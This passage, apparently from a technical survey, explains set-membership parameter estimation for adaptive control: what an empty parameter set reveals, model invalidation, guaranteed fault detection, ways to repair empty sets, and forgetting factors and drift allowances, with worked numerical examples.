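where M is the number of exogenous states, ε is the inherent Bellman error and λ₀ measures how well the anchors cover the least covered direction of the feature space. Misspecification again causes a lasting loss in every episode, and poorly chosen anchors increase it. In simulations of a storage operator trading at random prices, LSVI-PE had lower regret than an optimistic version of the same algorithm.

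If the agent doesn't know the transition rule or the reward function, any algorithm that never explores has regret proportional to K on some problem. The bound also covers only errors from the choice of features. If the shop's stock formula left out spoilage, its calculations for orders it never placed would be wrong, and the shop could not detect the mistake from the demand data alone.

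## Empty parameter sets and model invalidation

Set-membership identification has an advantage over LinUCB's ellipsoid and LSVI-UCB's bonus because its parameter set can become empty, which shows the agent that an assumption is wrong. But even when an assumption is wrong, the set can become empty late or never, and the agent can't tell from an empty set which assumption failed.

### Updating a polytope

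Engineers use these sets in adaptive model predictive control. At each step the controller plans several steps ahead, applies only the first planned input, then measures the system and plans again. In the robust version, the plan must keep the system within its safety limits for every parameter in the set and every disturbance within the assumed bound.

Suppose the system is x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w, where x is the state, u is the control input and the disturbance w is assumed to be at most 0.1 in size. Initially, a and b are known only to lie between 0 and 1. If x = u = 1 and the next state is 1.3, then a + b must lie between 1.2 and 1.4. Each limit is a line in the (a, b) plane, with the unfalsified parameters on one side. In higher dimensions, that side is a half-space. The new set is the part of the old one that lies in both half-spaces.

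The exact intersection gains corners and faces as observations accumulate, and storing it soon becomes impractical. Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2020), in *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control*, keep a polytope (a region with flat faces) whose face directions never change. Each update only moves the faces inwards. If H_i is the direction of face i and h_i is its position, the new position is

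h_i = max over θ of H_i·θ, subject to Hθ ≤ h(old) and the half-spaces from recent observations.

This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard solvers handle quickly. The controller solves one for each face of the box, which means four for a box in the plane. After the first observation above, the smallest possible value of a is 0.2, which requires b = 1. Likewise, the smallest possible value of b is 0.2, which requires a = 1. The box therefore shrinks to the range from 0.2 to 1 for each parameter.

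*Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet, 2020) proves that such polytopes never grow and keep the coverage guarantee of the exact intersection. If the disturbance bound is tight and the inputs keep exciting every direction, the polytope shrinks to the true parameter despite its fixed shape. In a simulation with three unknown parameters, the polytope shrank to 18.5% of its initial size after five steps, 12.8% after 100 and 0.25% after 5,000.

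When the old polytope and the new half-spaces have no point in common, the linear program is infeasible. Lu and colleagues solve an equivalent dual program, whose objective value then decreases without limit. The controller has to check for either outcome before it plans. A safety constraint that must hold for every parameter in the set holds trivially when the set is empty, so planning with an empty set would offer no protection.

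### Three observations and a silent interval

Suppose the model is y = θ + noise, with an assumed noise bound of 0.5. The true θ is 1.2, but the noise can reach 0.6.

| Observation | Actual noise | Values it permits | Set so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1.8 | +0.6 | 1.3 to 2.3 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.2 to 1.2 | empty |

The second observation violates the assumed bound. As in the slope example, it excludes the truth while narrowing the set, here from a width of 1 to 0.2. The contradiction appears only at the third observation, when θ would have to be both at least 1.3 and at most 1.2. That observation is within the assumed bound, so an agent that discarded it as faulty would return to the wrong set.

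With this model, the set after any number of observations runs from the largest reading minus 0.5 to the smallest reading plus 0.5. A single noise value greater than 0.5 in magnitude excludes the truth, but the set becomes empty only when two readings differ by more than 1. If the noise is uniform between −0.6 and 0.6, the set excludes the truth after six observations on average and becomes empty after 12. The silent interval between these events therefore averages six observations.

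It can also last forever. If the noise ranges from −0.3 to 0.6, as it might with a biased sensor, no two readings are more than 0.9 apart, so the set settles at 1.3 to 1.4 and never becomes empty.

### A test that can only refute

The question behind the empty-set test is more general than adaptive control. Smith and Doyle (1989), in *Model Invalidation*, asked whether a given model, with its stated uncertainty, could have produced a given set of data. Their models have two sources of uncertainty. One is additive noise, and the other is a bounded "perturbation" of the system itself, which stands for dynamics that the model leaves out. Written with P for the model, u for the known inputs and y for the measured outputs, the problem is to decide whether there exist

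a noise signal w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and a perturbation Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ 1 such that P, Δ, w and u together produce exactly y.

The limits are 1 because the model's weights set the scale. If no such pair exists, the data have invalidated the model. If one exists, this experiment has not invalidated the model, but another might. Smith and Doyle (1992) write in *Model Validation* that it is "never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it".

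This asymmetry arises because a correct structure, a constant parameter, a valid noise bound and sound measurements together guarantee that the set contains the true parameter. An empty set therefore proves that at least one of these assumptions is false, but a non-empty set doesn't confirm them, because a wrong model may also reproduce the data. The test requires only a precise statement of what the model allows, with no assumptions about the physical system.

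Smith and Doyle (1992) look for the smallest noise and perturbation that can explain the data, which is more informative than a yes-or-no answer. In the three-observation example, a noise bound of 0.4 is enough to explain the first two readings, but explaining all three requires 0.55. They suggest monitoring this minimum while a controller is running. A gradual rise could indicate wear, and a sudden jump could indicate a failure.

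However, either noise or a perturbation can often explain the same discrepancy. Suppose a model predicts an output equal to the input, and an input of 1 gives an output of 1.3. Either noise of 0.3 or a gain 30% higher than the model's would explain this. An input of 2 would help separate the two, since a constant offset would give 2.3 and a higher gain would give 2.6. The difference matters for control because a change in gain can make a feedback loop unstable, which additive noise cannot do in a linear model. Smith and Doyle note that engineers run many experiments to tell the two apart.

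### What keeps a wrong set from becoming empty

A generous noise bound protects the truth from exclusion, but it also makes wrong models harder to reject. In the earlier vehicle example, braking distance is the square of speed, but the agent assumes distance = θ × speed. The best line is never more than 0.172 from the curve at speeds between 0 and 1. If the agent's noise bound exceeds the true one by 0.18, the best line therefore fits every possible observation, and the set can never become empty. With enough data from all speeds, and noise that comes close to its true limits, the set shrinks to slopes between 0.82 and 0.85. All of these slopes underestimate the true distance at top speed, which is 1, yet the set never becomes empty to reveal the error. The extra margin would have to be 0.25 before the set included the true distance at top speed.

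Lu and colleagues calculate how much of the set a loose bound can leave behind when the model is correct. If the assumed disturbance set extends at most ρ beyond the tight one, every parameter that survives in the long run is within

ρ·√(N/β)

of the truth. Here β measures how much information any N consecutive inputs provide about the least explored direction. With ρ = 0.05, N = 10 and β = 10, the limit is 0.05. With β = 0.1 it is 0.5, and a parameter could then change considerably without leaving the set.

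Some looseness is hard to avoid when the agent measures the state with noise, because the effect of that noise on its predictions depends on the unknown parameters. *Online Coreset Selection for Learning Dynamic Systems* (2025) bounds this effect by its worst case over the parameters still in the set, which preserves coverage but leaves the set larger.

The empty-set test does not work if the agent estimates the noise bound from the same data. *Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning for linear discrete-time systems with robust stability guarantees* (2022) uses a linear program to find a bound on the prediction error, then multiplies it by a factor above 1 to allow for the limited amount of data. If an agent takes the smallest bound that fits its data and enlarges it, those data cannot give an empty set, however wrong the model is. The agent can invalidate the model only by testing new observations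 against a bound it has already fixed.

Approximating the set can also hide a contradiction. In the example with a and b, suppose the second observation has x = 1, u = −1 and a next state of 0.3, so a − b lies between 0.2 and 0.4. If the controller kept only the box from the first update, its new box has a between 0.4 and 1 and b between 0.2 and 0.8. The tightest box around the exact intersection is much smaller, with a between 0.7 and 0.9 and b between 0.4 and 0.6.

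A third observation, again with x = u = 1, gives a next state of 0.95. This requires a + b to be at most 1.05, while the first observation required at least 1.2. No point in the tight box meets the new limit, so the controller detects the contradiction. The loose box still contains many points that do, so the controller shrinks it again and misses the contradiction. Lu and colleagues reduce this problem by intersecting the half-spaces from several recent observations before they fit the polytope. *A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems* (2019) also uses a moving window, but encloses the result in a cube, which takes less memory but can be even looser.

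The choice of shape can determine whether the agent detects a fault at all. *Ellipsotopes* (2021) compares several shapes on a simulated fault, using a test that checks samples against a set of possible states. With ellipsotopes, which combine features of ellipsoids and zonotopes (a family of polytopes), the test detected the fault after 26.6 steps on average. With constrained zonotopes, which had to over-approximate the set, the test took 59.0 steps, or missed the fault when the simplification was too severe. It also missed the fault with plain ellipsoids.

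A short memory has a similar effect. Suppose the readings in the three-observation example arrive in the order 1.8, 1.0, 0.7, and the agent intersects only the intervals from the latest two. The first pair leaves 1.3 to 1.5, and the second leaves 0.5 to 1.2. The agent never compares 1.8 with 0.7, so it detects no contradiction, although in this case forgetting 1.8 also removes the reading that excluded the truth.

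Finally, the inputs may not test the part of the model that is wrong. If u = 0 throughout, the observations contain no information about b. This is a particular risk when a controller works well, because it holds the system near its target with small, repetitive inputs. Lu and colleagues add a reward for informative inputs to the controller's objective. In one comparison, the set after 100 steps was 16.6% of its initial size, compared with 18.3% without the reward. Parsi and colleagues predict how each input would shrink the set, and favour inputs that would improve the worst-case cost. Both approaches choose inputs using the current set, which may already exclude the truth, so neither is a dedicated search for contradictions.

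### Four explanations of an empty set

An empty set has at least four possible causes, and all of them can explain the readings 1.0, 1.8 and 0.7.

| Cause | Explanation of the three readings | Further evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong noise bound | The noise reaches at least 0.55 | Violations occur at all times and inputs, and a slightly larger bound explains everything |
| Wrong structure | The output also depends on something the model omits | The same inputs or conditions keep producing the contradiction |
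| Changed parameter | θ fell from at least 1.3 to at most 1.2 before the third reading | Earlier readings agree with one another, and so do later ones |
| Bad measurement | The reading of 1.8 or 0.7 is faulty | The contradiction disappears when the agent removes a few isolated readings |

The order of the readings matters only if something changed over time. If the noise bound is wrong, shuffling the data makes no difference to the final set. A change in θ divides the data into two periods, each consistent on its own. But a few observations are rarely enough to identify the cause, and several causes can occur together. A wrong model structure can also look like a changed parameter. If the vehicle drives slowly for a month and then fast for a month, the best-fitting slope for braking distance will rise even though the brakes are the same.

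Trying to remove bad measurements can leave several plausible sets. Suppose the three readings come from three sensors measuring the same quantity at once, and at most one sensor is faulty. The intervals for 1.0 and 1.8 overlap from 1.3 to 1.5, while those for 1.0 and 0.7 overlap from 0.5 to 1.2. The agent cannot tell which pair to trust. The same ambiguity arises in *Resilient Set-based State Estimation for Linear Time-Invariant Systems Using Zonotopes* (2022), where an attacker controls some of the sensors. If the number of compromised sensors is within the assumed limit, at least one group of the required size has an intersection that contains the true state. Other groups may have non-empty intersections that exclude it, so the agent has to keep all the non-empty intersections to preserve coverage.

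An alarm can also come from ordinary noise that has no hard limit. Suppose the noise is normal and the agent sets its bound at three standard deviations, so 99.7% of readings fall within it. The set for a single unknown θ has an even chance of excluding the truth within about 260 readings, and it typically becomes empty after about 500. The system has not changed, but the assumed bound was wrong from the start. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (2026) replaces the hard bound with a high-probability limit on the noise's sample covariance, which also works for unbounded noise. The resulting set contains the true parameters with a stated probability, so a contradiction is strong evidence against the assumptions but no longer proof. The same issue arises when agents intersect statistical confidence sets.

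Rare outliers are even more disruptive, because one extreme reading can empty a set that thousands of accurate readings have narrowed. In a simulation in *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (2026), the assumed error in each distance measurement was 2%, but one reading in ten could have a much larger error. The method sometimes had to enlarge the noise bounds to obtain a non-empty set before it could locate the target.

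### Finding a faulty thruster

Fault diagnosis methods treat an empty parameter set as a sign of a fault, on the assumption that a parameter has changed. Tsolakis, Ferranti and Reppa (2024), in *Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems*, apply this to a simulated boat with left, right and bow thrusters. Each thruster has an unknown effectiveness between 0 and 1, where 1 is healthy. While the boat is healthy, the set shrinks towards 1 for all three. If a new measurement is incompatible with the set, the algorithm declares a fault.

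To find the faulty thruster, the algorithm keeps the last set from before the alarm, then starts again from the full range and builds a new set. It compares each thruster's range in the two sets. The left thruster may still be healthy if its ranges overlap, such as 0.9 to 1 before the alarm and 0.8 to 1 now. If the right thruster's range was 0.9 to 1 and is now 0.1 to 0.4, that thruster must have changed, provided the noise bounds hold.

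In one simulation, the right thruster's effectiveness fell to 0.2 after 20 seconds. The algorithm detected the fault 0.56 seconds later when it used a polytope with extra faces, and 1 second later when it used a simple box. Detection also depends on how the boat is moving. The bow thruster's effectiveness appears in the equations only as a multiplier of the thrust the controller requests, so if the controller doesn't use that thruster, the algorithm cannot detect from the data that it has failed.

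Tsolakis and colleagues also tested an older version of the method on a simulated healthy boat. This version allowed for disturbances from wind and waves but ignored sensor errors. The set became empty several times, and each time the algorithm would have reported a fault. Allowing for both disturbances and sensor errors removed the false alarms. The guarantee against false alarms depends on the bounds for both. The method can still miss faults, because a small loss of effectiveness may leave the thruster's true value inside the healthy set.

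### How long a fault can stay hidden

The most useful guarantee for a safety engineer is a limit on the silent interval. Harirchi and Ozay (2016), in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, provide one for faults that the engineer can model in advance. They define a fault as T-detectable if

B_T(healthy) ∩ B_T(faulty) = ∅,

where B_T is the set of all input and output sequences of length T that a model can produce. No sequence of T observations from the faulty system can then fit the healthy model. An agent that repeatedly tests its latest T observations is therefore certain to detect a persistent fault of this kind within T steps, and it doesn't need to store older data.

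For example, suppose a tank should hold a constant but unknown level, and each reading is accurate to within 0.5. A leak lowers the level by 0.5 per step. Over five readings the level falls by 2, and the measurement errors can be just large enough to make the readings consistent with a constant level. Over six readings it falls by 2.5, and no permitted errors can do so, so the leak is 6-detectable.

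For some faults, no finite window of data guarantees detection. In the model y = θ + noise, with a valid noise bound of 0.5, suppose a fault raises θ from 1.2 to 2.0. Readings between 1.5 and 1.7 are consistent with both values, and in the worst case every reading falls in that range. With random noise, the fault would almost certainly be detected eventually, but T-detectability requires guaranteed detection even under the least favourable noise.

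The systems that Harirchi and Ozay study can switch between several modes, such as a pump being on or off. The agent may not observe which mode is active, so the test must consider every possible sequence of modes. This makes the test a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program with added yes-or-no variables. As before, the data are inconsistent with the model exactly when the program is infeasible. The engineer finds the window length T before the system starts running, by trying longer and longer windows until the healthy and faulty models can no longer produce the same data. For models without switching, inputs, noise or uncertainty, checking a window of 2n + 1 steps is enough to determine whether a finite T exists, where n is the number of state variables.

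The main example is a building with four rooms and two pumps that send warm water through concrete slabs. The valve of the second pump sticks halfway, which is hard to notice because the temperatures stay in their normal range. The fault is 8-detectable with measurements every five minutes, so it can go undetected for at most about 40 minutes. In a simulation where the fault began at sample 51, the agent detected it at sample 53.

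The choice of sensors strongly affected this limit. In a comparison that included noise and uncertainty, measuring all four rooms and both slabs required a window of six samples, while measuring only two rooms and the second slab required seven. With sensors in all four rooms and none in the slabs, even 100 samples were not enough. The same four sensors needed only two samples without noise or uncertainty, so an analysis that ignored noise and uncertainty would have missed the problem.

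Harirchi and Ozay also consider a valve that closes properly but opens only halfway. While the second pump is off, the faulty system behaves exactly like a healthy one, so no finite T guarantees detection. They restore the guarantee by requiring the pump to be on at a specified point in the window, which again gives T = 8. In their simulation, the fault was present from the start, but the pump was off for the first 30 samples, and the agent detected the fault only when the pump came on at sample 31.

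*Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (2017) extends the approach to distinguish between several modelled faults by checking whether any two of the models can produce the same data over T steps. An unmodelled fault may still empty the set and raise an alarm, but there is no limit on how long detection takes. The guarantee also assumes that the healthy model is correct. If a loose noise bound or an omitted effect allows that model to produce data that the real healthy system never would, some faults will take longer to detect or will never be detected.

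## Repairing a parameter set that has become empty

An agent whose parameter set has become empty still needs a non-empty set to plan with. It can drop some observations, widen the noise bound or discard old data. Each of these repairs can produce such a set, but the new set may also exclude the truth.

In the three-observation example, the readings are 1.0, 1.8 and 0.7, and the true θ is 1.2. Only the reading of 1.8 violates the assumed noise bound of 0.5.

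### Dropping observations

The q-relaxed intersection of m sets contains every point that belongs to at least m − q of them. With q = 0, it is the ordinary intersection. With q = 1, the agent in the example keeps every value that at least two readings permit. The repaired set consists of two intervals, 0.5 to 1.2 and 1.3 to 1.5, and the true value is at the edge of the lower one. The agent doesn't have to decide which reading is faulty, but a robust planner has to guard against the values in both intervals.

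*Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* instead tries to find the faulty readings. It solves an optimisation problem that always has a solution and shows which measurements exceed their bounds, then removes those measurements or widens their bounds. The answer can be ambiguous. If the agent in the example minimises the total excess over the bounds, every θ from 1.2 to 1.3 gives the same total of 0.1. At 1.2 the excess comes entirely from the reading of 1.8, and at 1.3 entirely from the reading of 0.7.

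The relaxed intersection is certain to contain the truth if at most q observations violate their bounds, so q is an assumption. *Contractor Filters* (Rohou, 2026) defines q as the maximum number of violations in any window of a given length. Picking the smallest q that leaves a non-empty set isn't safe. After the first two readings in the example, q = 0 leaves 1.3 to 1.5, which excludes the truth. If the noise is uniform between −0.6 and 0.6, each reading has a one-in-six chance of violating the bound of 0.5. In a window of ten readings, the guarantee then holds only 48% of the time with q = 1, and about 98% of the time with q = 4. But with q = 4 only six readings have to agree, so the set is wider.

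The calculation is fast with one parameter. The agent sorts the endpoints of the m intervals and counts how many intervals cover each stretch, which takes time of order m·log m. With several parameters, trying every combination of observations to drop soon becomes impractical, since there are about 75 million ways to drop 5 out of 100. The agent can instead divide the parameter space into small boxes and count how many observations each box is compatible with, although the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

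Rohou uses the relaxed intersection to estimate a moving robot's position. The method uses contractors, operations that shrink a box without removing any feasible point. In simulations with outliers and ambiguous landmarks, the resulting set contained the true position in every configuration tested. A particle filter, which represents possible positions by random samples, became less reliable when the measurements had a persistent bias or the map had repeated features.

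However, Rohou's method also intersects the result with the set carried forward from the previous step, and it does not relax this intersection. If an agent used the same rule for a fixed parameter, a single window with more than q violations could permanently exclude the true value.

### Widening the noise bound

If the noise bound is wrong, the agent can look for the smallest bound that explains all its data. For a linear system, Li and colleagues calculate it as

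w̄ = min over θ of max over t of ‖x(t+1) − θz(t)‖,

where the norm is the largest component in absolute value. In the three-observation example, w̄ is half the distance between the largest and smallest readings, or 0.55. This bound leaves only θ = 1.25, so the agent becomes certain of a wrong value. A bound of 0.6 leaves 1.2 to 1.3, which includes the truth. In general, the repaired set here is 1.25 plus or minus whatever the agent adds to 0.55, so its width depends entirely on the margin the agent chooses.

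Noise that has not yet reached its limit can make w̄ too small, and so can a fitted θ that absorbs some of the noise. Li and colleagues bound the shortfall by a sum of two terms, one for each cause. For common distributions such as the uniform, the shortfall shrinks about as fast as 1/T, and so does the margin they add to w̄. The resulting set contains the truth with a chosen probability.

If the noise in the example is uniform between −0.6 and 0.6, 95% coverage requires a margin of about 0.38 after three readings, 0.16 after ten and 0.02 after 100. But the agent can calculate these margins only if it knows how often the noise comes close to its limit, and it may not know this if its noise bound has just failed.

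A simpler repair is to multiply w̄ by a fixed factor, as in *Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning for linear discrete-time systems with robust stability guarantees*. The factor can be close to 1 when there is plenty of informative data, but in the example the set still excludes the true parameters at a factor of 1.05 and includes them at 1.1.

The task is easier if the agent can observe the disturbances directly. The controller in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (2025) enlarges its disturbance set to include each new disturbance and never shrinks it. Even so, the agent can't determine the exact limit from past disturbances. The smallest interval containing n independent scalar disturbances from a continuous distribution has a 2/(n + 1) chance of excluding the next one.

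Econometricians have a similar repair for empty sets. *Simple Inference on Functionals of Set-Identified Parameters Defined by Linear Moments* (2018) relaxes a model's conditions until some parameter satisfies them. If the necessary relaxation shrinks faster than 1/√n, the inference is valid for the true parameter. Otherwise the model is misspecified, and the inference is valid only for a pseudo-true value. An agent could check its noise bound the same way, by monitoring whether the extra width the bound needs shrinks as data accumulate.

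### Starting with a bound that is too large

An agent can also start with a generous noise bound and reduce it. In *Novel Blind Variants of the OBE Algorithm*, Nayeri, Lin and Deller do this with a bounding-ellipsoid algorithm, which encloses the feasible parameters in an ellipsoid instead of a polytope and estimates the bound as it runs. They prove that the ellipsoid cannot shrink to a point if the assumed bound stays too large. Their algorithm's parameter estimates converge to the truth if the inputs are informative, the noise keeps returning close to its limits, and some technical conditions hold.

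In one simulation with 12 unknown coefficients, the assumed limit on the squared noise started 50% too high. The new algorithm converged within 2,000 steps, but the conventional one did not converge well to the true coefficients.

If the agent's bound is too large, *Online Coreset Selection for Learning Dynamic Systems* gives a limit on the loss of precision much like the one from Lu and colleagues, with an extra term if the agent discards less informative observations. There is no comparable limit on the harm from a bound that is too small, which is a good reason to err on the large side.

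### Resetting the set

If the parameter has changed, the simplest response is to discard all the old observations. In the example, keeping only the latest reading leaves a set from 0.2 to 1.2. This set includes the truth, but it is 1.0 wide, compared with 0.2 before the contradiction. The result also depends on the latest reading being sound. If the readings had arrived in the order 1.0, 0.7, 1.8, the same reset would have left 1.3 to 2.3, which excludes the truth.

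Huang and Liu's *Final Project Report* (1992) includes a paper by Rao and Huang with a less drastic method for ellipsoids. The current ellipsoid contains every θ for which

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ P⁻¹ (θ − θ̂) ≤ σ²,

where θ̂ is the centre, the matrix P sets the shape and σ² sets the size. A new observation y with input x permits only parameters for which (y − xᵀθ)² ≤ γ², where γ is the noise bound. The algorithm combines the two inequalities with a weight g between 0 and 1:

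(1 − g)·(θ − θ̂)ᵀ P⁻¹ (θ − θ̂) + g·(y − xᵀθ)² ≤ (1 − g)·σ² + g·γ².

This inequality describes a new ellipsoid that contains every point in the old ellipsoid that is consistent with the observation. The algorithm chooses the weight g, up to a maximum, to minimize the new σ². If the new σ² is negative, no point in the old ellipsoid is consistent with the observation.

The "rescue procedure" then raises the old σ² just enough to prevent this, adds a further constant and repeats the update. Raising γ would also work, but Rao and Huang prefer to enlarge the ellipsoid because this moves its centre towards the new parameter. In the three-observation example, the set before the contradiction is 1.4 ± 0.1. Widening it to 1.4 ± 0.3 makes it overlap the third reading's range of 1.1 to 1.2, and this overlap is much narrower than the set after a full reset. The enlarged set always overlaps the new observation's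 range, but the overlap may not contain the true value.

Rao and Huang tested the algorithm on a simulated system with two coefficients, one of which changed by 100% at step 500. In most runs the set did not become empty. The true parameter left the ellipsoid at the jump, and the algorithm usually recaptured it within 50 steps without a rescue, because the new ellipsoid, unlike an exact intersection, can extend beyond the old one. But the ellipsoids shrank after the jump, so the agent would have been more confident during those steps even though its set excluded the truth. In another run the jump immediately made σ² negative, and the rescue recaptured the parameter at step 501, which was better for the agent than when the jump went undetected.

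They also compared the algorithm with a version of least squares that multiplies the weight of past data by a forgetting factor at each step. With a factor of 0.9, the least-squares estimates followed the jump quickly but fluctuated a lot. With 0.99 they were smoother, but in a test with truncated Gaussian noise they followed the jump more slowly than the ellipsoid's centre did. The algorithm tracked well on a small system after a single jump, but the simulations don't test what a rescue does after a faulty reading.

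Nayeri and colleagues describe an alternative called selective forgetting, which removes previously accepted observations until σ² is positive again. If the agent in the example removed its oldest readings first, it would drop 1.0 and then 1.8, and end up with the same set as after a full reset.

### Avoiding intersections

Intersecting statistical confidence sets can also leave an agent with an empty set if the target drifts. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct intervals that all contain their targets at once with probability at least 1 − α, however long the agent collects data. If the target never changes, the intersection of all the intervals so far is just as valid as the latest one and often narrower.

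One existing remedy, used in online experiments, is to discard the data and start again. Howard and colleagues object that the experimenter then goes from a very precise estimate to knowing almost nothing in one step, and that the estimate just before the reset may be misleading. They recommend using the latest interval without intersecting it with earlier ones. For noise with a standard deviation of 1 and α = 0.05, one of their formulas gives the average of the first t observations plus or minus

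1.7·√((log log(2t) + 3.84)/t).

In the earlier example, the mean is 0 for 900 steps and then jumps to 1. Without chance variation, the intersection becomes empty about 310 steps after the jump. Ten steps before that, it runs from 0.131 to 0.137, which looks extremely precise but is far from the current mean. The latest interval at that same step runs from 0.13 to 0.37.

The latest interval also excludes the current mean of 1. Howard and colleagues guarantee coverage of the average of all the means so far, which is 0.25 at that point. That average is the right target in their application, where they estimate the average effect of a treatment on everyone in an experiment so far. A controller usually needs the current value, so a reset can be better despite the sudden loss of precision. Fifty steps after a reset, the interval would be about 1 ± 0.56.

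### Matching the repair to the cause

| Repair | Set in the example | Contains 1.2? | Most suitable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop any one reading | 0.5 to 1.2 and 1.3 to 1.5 | Yes | Bad measurement |
| Widen the bound to 0.55 | 1.25 only | No | None, without a margin |
| Widen the bound to 0.6 | 1.2 to 1.3 | Yes | Wrong noise bound |
| Keep only the latest reading | 0.2 to 1.2 | Yes | Changed parameter |

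A repair that assumes the wrong cause can delay learning. Suppose an agent takes the relaxed intersection of its latest ten readings with q = 3, which allows up to three outliers, and the parameter makes a large jump. The agent treats the first three new readings as outliers and keeps the old value. The set is empty while the window contains four to six new readings, and the agent adopts the new value only after the seventh new reading.

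None of these repairs corrects a wrong model structure. Correcting it requires a different model class. In the braking example, a wider noise bound can hide the error. If most tests were run at low speed, dropping outliers would remove the few high-speed stops that reveal the error. After a reset, the line could fit the latest speeds well until the vehicle's speed changed again.

### Acting before the cause is known

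Until the agent has identified the cause, a controller can return to the initial set it had before collecting any data. In *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025), every later set is a subset of the initial one, so returning to it makes the controller as cautious as it was before learning. If the noise bound may have caused the contradiction, the controller must widen that bound too.

The fallback can come too late. Suppose a vehicle has learned a braking distance of 0.73 to 0.77 at top speed and is now 0.8 from an obstacle. If its initial set allowed distances up to 1.2, no plan is safe for that whole set, and braking at once may not prevent a collision. To guarantee the fallback, the controller must always have a plan that is safe for the whole initial set, which gives up some of the benefit of learning.

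A controller that starts learning again after a reset also needs a safeguard while its estimates are poor. *Adaptive MPPI with Online Disturbance Covariance Estimation* (2026) analyses this problem for a controller that estimates the size and correlations of its disturbances. Early in learning, the adaptive controller may have no stability guarantee even though the same controller with a fixed, conservative estimate does. The controller can use the conservative estimate until its new one is accurate enough for the adaptive guarantee to apply.

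## Forgetting old data and allowing for drift

An agent that repairs its uncertainty set only after a contradiction may already have acted on a wrong set for some time. If it expects its environment to change, it can instead weaken old evidence on a schedule. It can drop old observations, give them less weight, or enlarge the set at each step by the most the truth could have moved.

### Windows and forgetting factors

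A sliding window of length W keeps the latest W observations and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. With a forgetting factor λ slightly below 1, an observation that is k steps old has weight λᵏ. (This λ is not the constant that stabilises the confidence ellipsoid.)

The agent in the earlier example estimates a mean from observations with a noise standard deviation of 1. With λ = 0.99, its weights add up to 1/(1 − λ) = 100 in the long run, and their squares add up to about 50.25. The variance of the weighted average is 50.25/100², or 1/199, so the estimate is as precise as a plain average of 199 observations. The half-width of the 95% interval then stays at about 0.14 however long the agent runs.

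If the mean drifts steadily, the estimate lags behind it by the drift per step times the average age of the data, which is λ/(1 − λ) = 99 steps. A drift of 0.001 per step causes a lag of 0.099, and the interval then contains the current mean about 71% of the time. Doubling the drift to 0.002 doubles the lag to 0.198 and reduces coverage to about 20%. To get back to 95%, the agent has to add the lag to the half-width, which requires a limit on the drift.

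A window of 199 observations gives the same half-width and the same lag. The two methods differ after a jump, such as the earlier one from 0 to 1 after 900 steps.

| Method | 95% half-width at the jump | Steps until the interval typically reaches the new mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all data | 0.07 | about 210,000 |
| Window of 199 | 0.14 | 172 |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.14 | 197 |

The window recovers slightly sooner than the forgetting factor and has no trace of the old mean after 199 steps. However, the agent must store every observation in the window, whereas the forgetting factor requires only running totals.

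A shorter window reduces the lag but increases the noise. For a drift of 0.001 per step, the sum of the half-width and the lag is smallest, at 0.235, with a window of about 157 steps. If the drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the sum doubles. The minimum sum therefore grows as the cube root of the drift rate, and more data cannot reduce it.

### Enlarging the set by the greatest drift

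Set-membership methods can allow for drift directly. Before the agent uses a new observation, it widens the old set by the greatest change it considers possible in one step, then intersects as usual. If the noise bound and the drift limit both hold, the set always contains the current parameter.

The three readings in the earlier example were 1.0, 1.8 and 0.7, and the assumed noise bound was 0.5. If the agent also allows θ to move by up to 0.15 between readings, the first reading's range of 0.5 to 1.5 widens to 0.35 to 1.65. The second reading gives a range of 1.3 to 2.3, so the agent keeps 1.3 to 1.65 and widens that to 1.15 to 1.8. The third gives 0.2 to 1.2, which leaves 1.15 to 1.2.

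The set is no longer empty, so the allowance for drift hides the real fault, which was a noise value above the bound. θ was constant at 1.2, and after the second reading the set still excluded it.

The allowance also reduces precision when θ is constant. With noise spread uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5 and an allowance of 0.001 per step, the set's average width settles at about 0.08. Without the allowance, it would shrink towards zero.

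With several parameters, an ellipsoid widened by the same amount in every direction is no longer an ellipsoid, so the agent has to enclose the result in a new one. Watkins (1995), in *Parameter Set Estimation of Time Varying Systems*, derives the smallest enclosing ellipsoid and two approximations that take less computation, one of which multiplies the old ellipsoid by a single factor. This factor has to be large enough for the narrowest direction. If the half-widths are 1 and 0.1 and the drift limit is 0.05, the factor must be 1.5, which widens the long direction to 1.5 when 1.05 would be enough. Watkins notes that designers often choose a constant factor by rule of thumb, in which case the ellipsoid is not guaranteed to keep containing the true parameters.

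### Recursive least squares with forgetting

With a forgetting factor, the agent can update a least-squares estimate one observation at a time. Let φ be the row of inputs at step k, y the measured output and θ̂ the estimate. Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *SIFt-RLS*, write the update as

R(k+1) = λ·R(k) + φᵀφ,

θ̂(k+1) = θ̂(k) + R(k+1)⁻¹·φᵀ·(y − φ·θ̂(k)).

The matrix R measures how much information the agent has in each direction, and its inverse is called the covariance matrix. For a single mean, φ is always 1 and R settles at 100 when λ = 0.99. Each new reading then moves the estimate by 1% of the prediction error. With λ = 1, R keeps growing, and after 10,000 readings each new one moves the estimate by only about 0.01% of the error.

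An interval based on R alone has a half-width of 1.96/√100, or about 0.20, instead of the correct 0.14, because the noise in the estimate depends on the squares of the weights, while R adds up the weights themselves. The agent can correct this by keeping a second matrix with squared weights, or it can accept the wider interval.

### Covariance windup

The first equation multiplies R by λ in every direction, but φᵀφ adds information only in the directions the current inputs test. In the other directions, R shrinks towards zero and the uncertainty set grows without limit. Engineers call this covariance windup.

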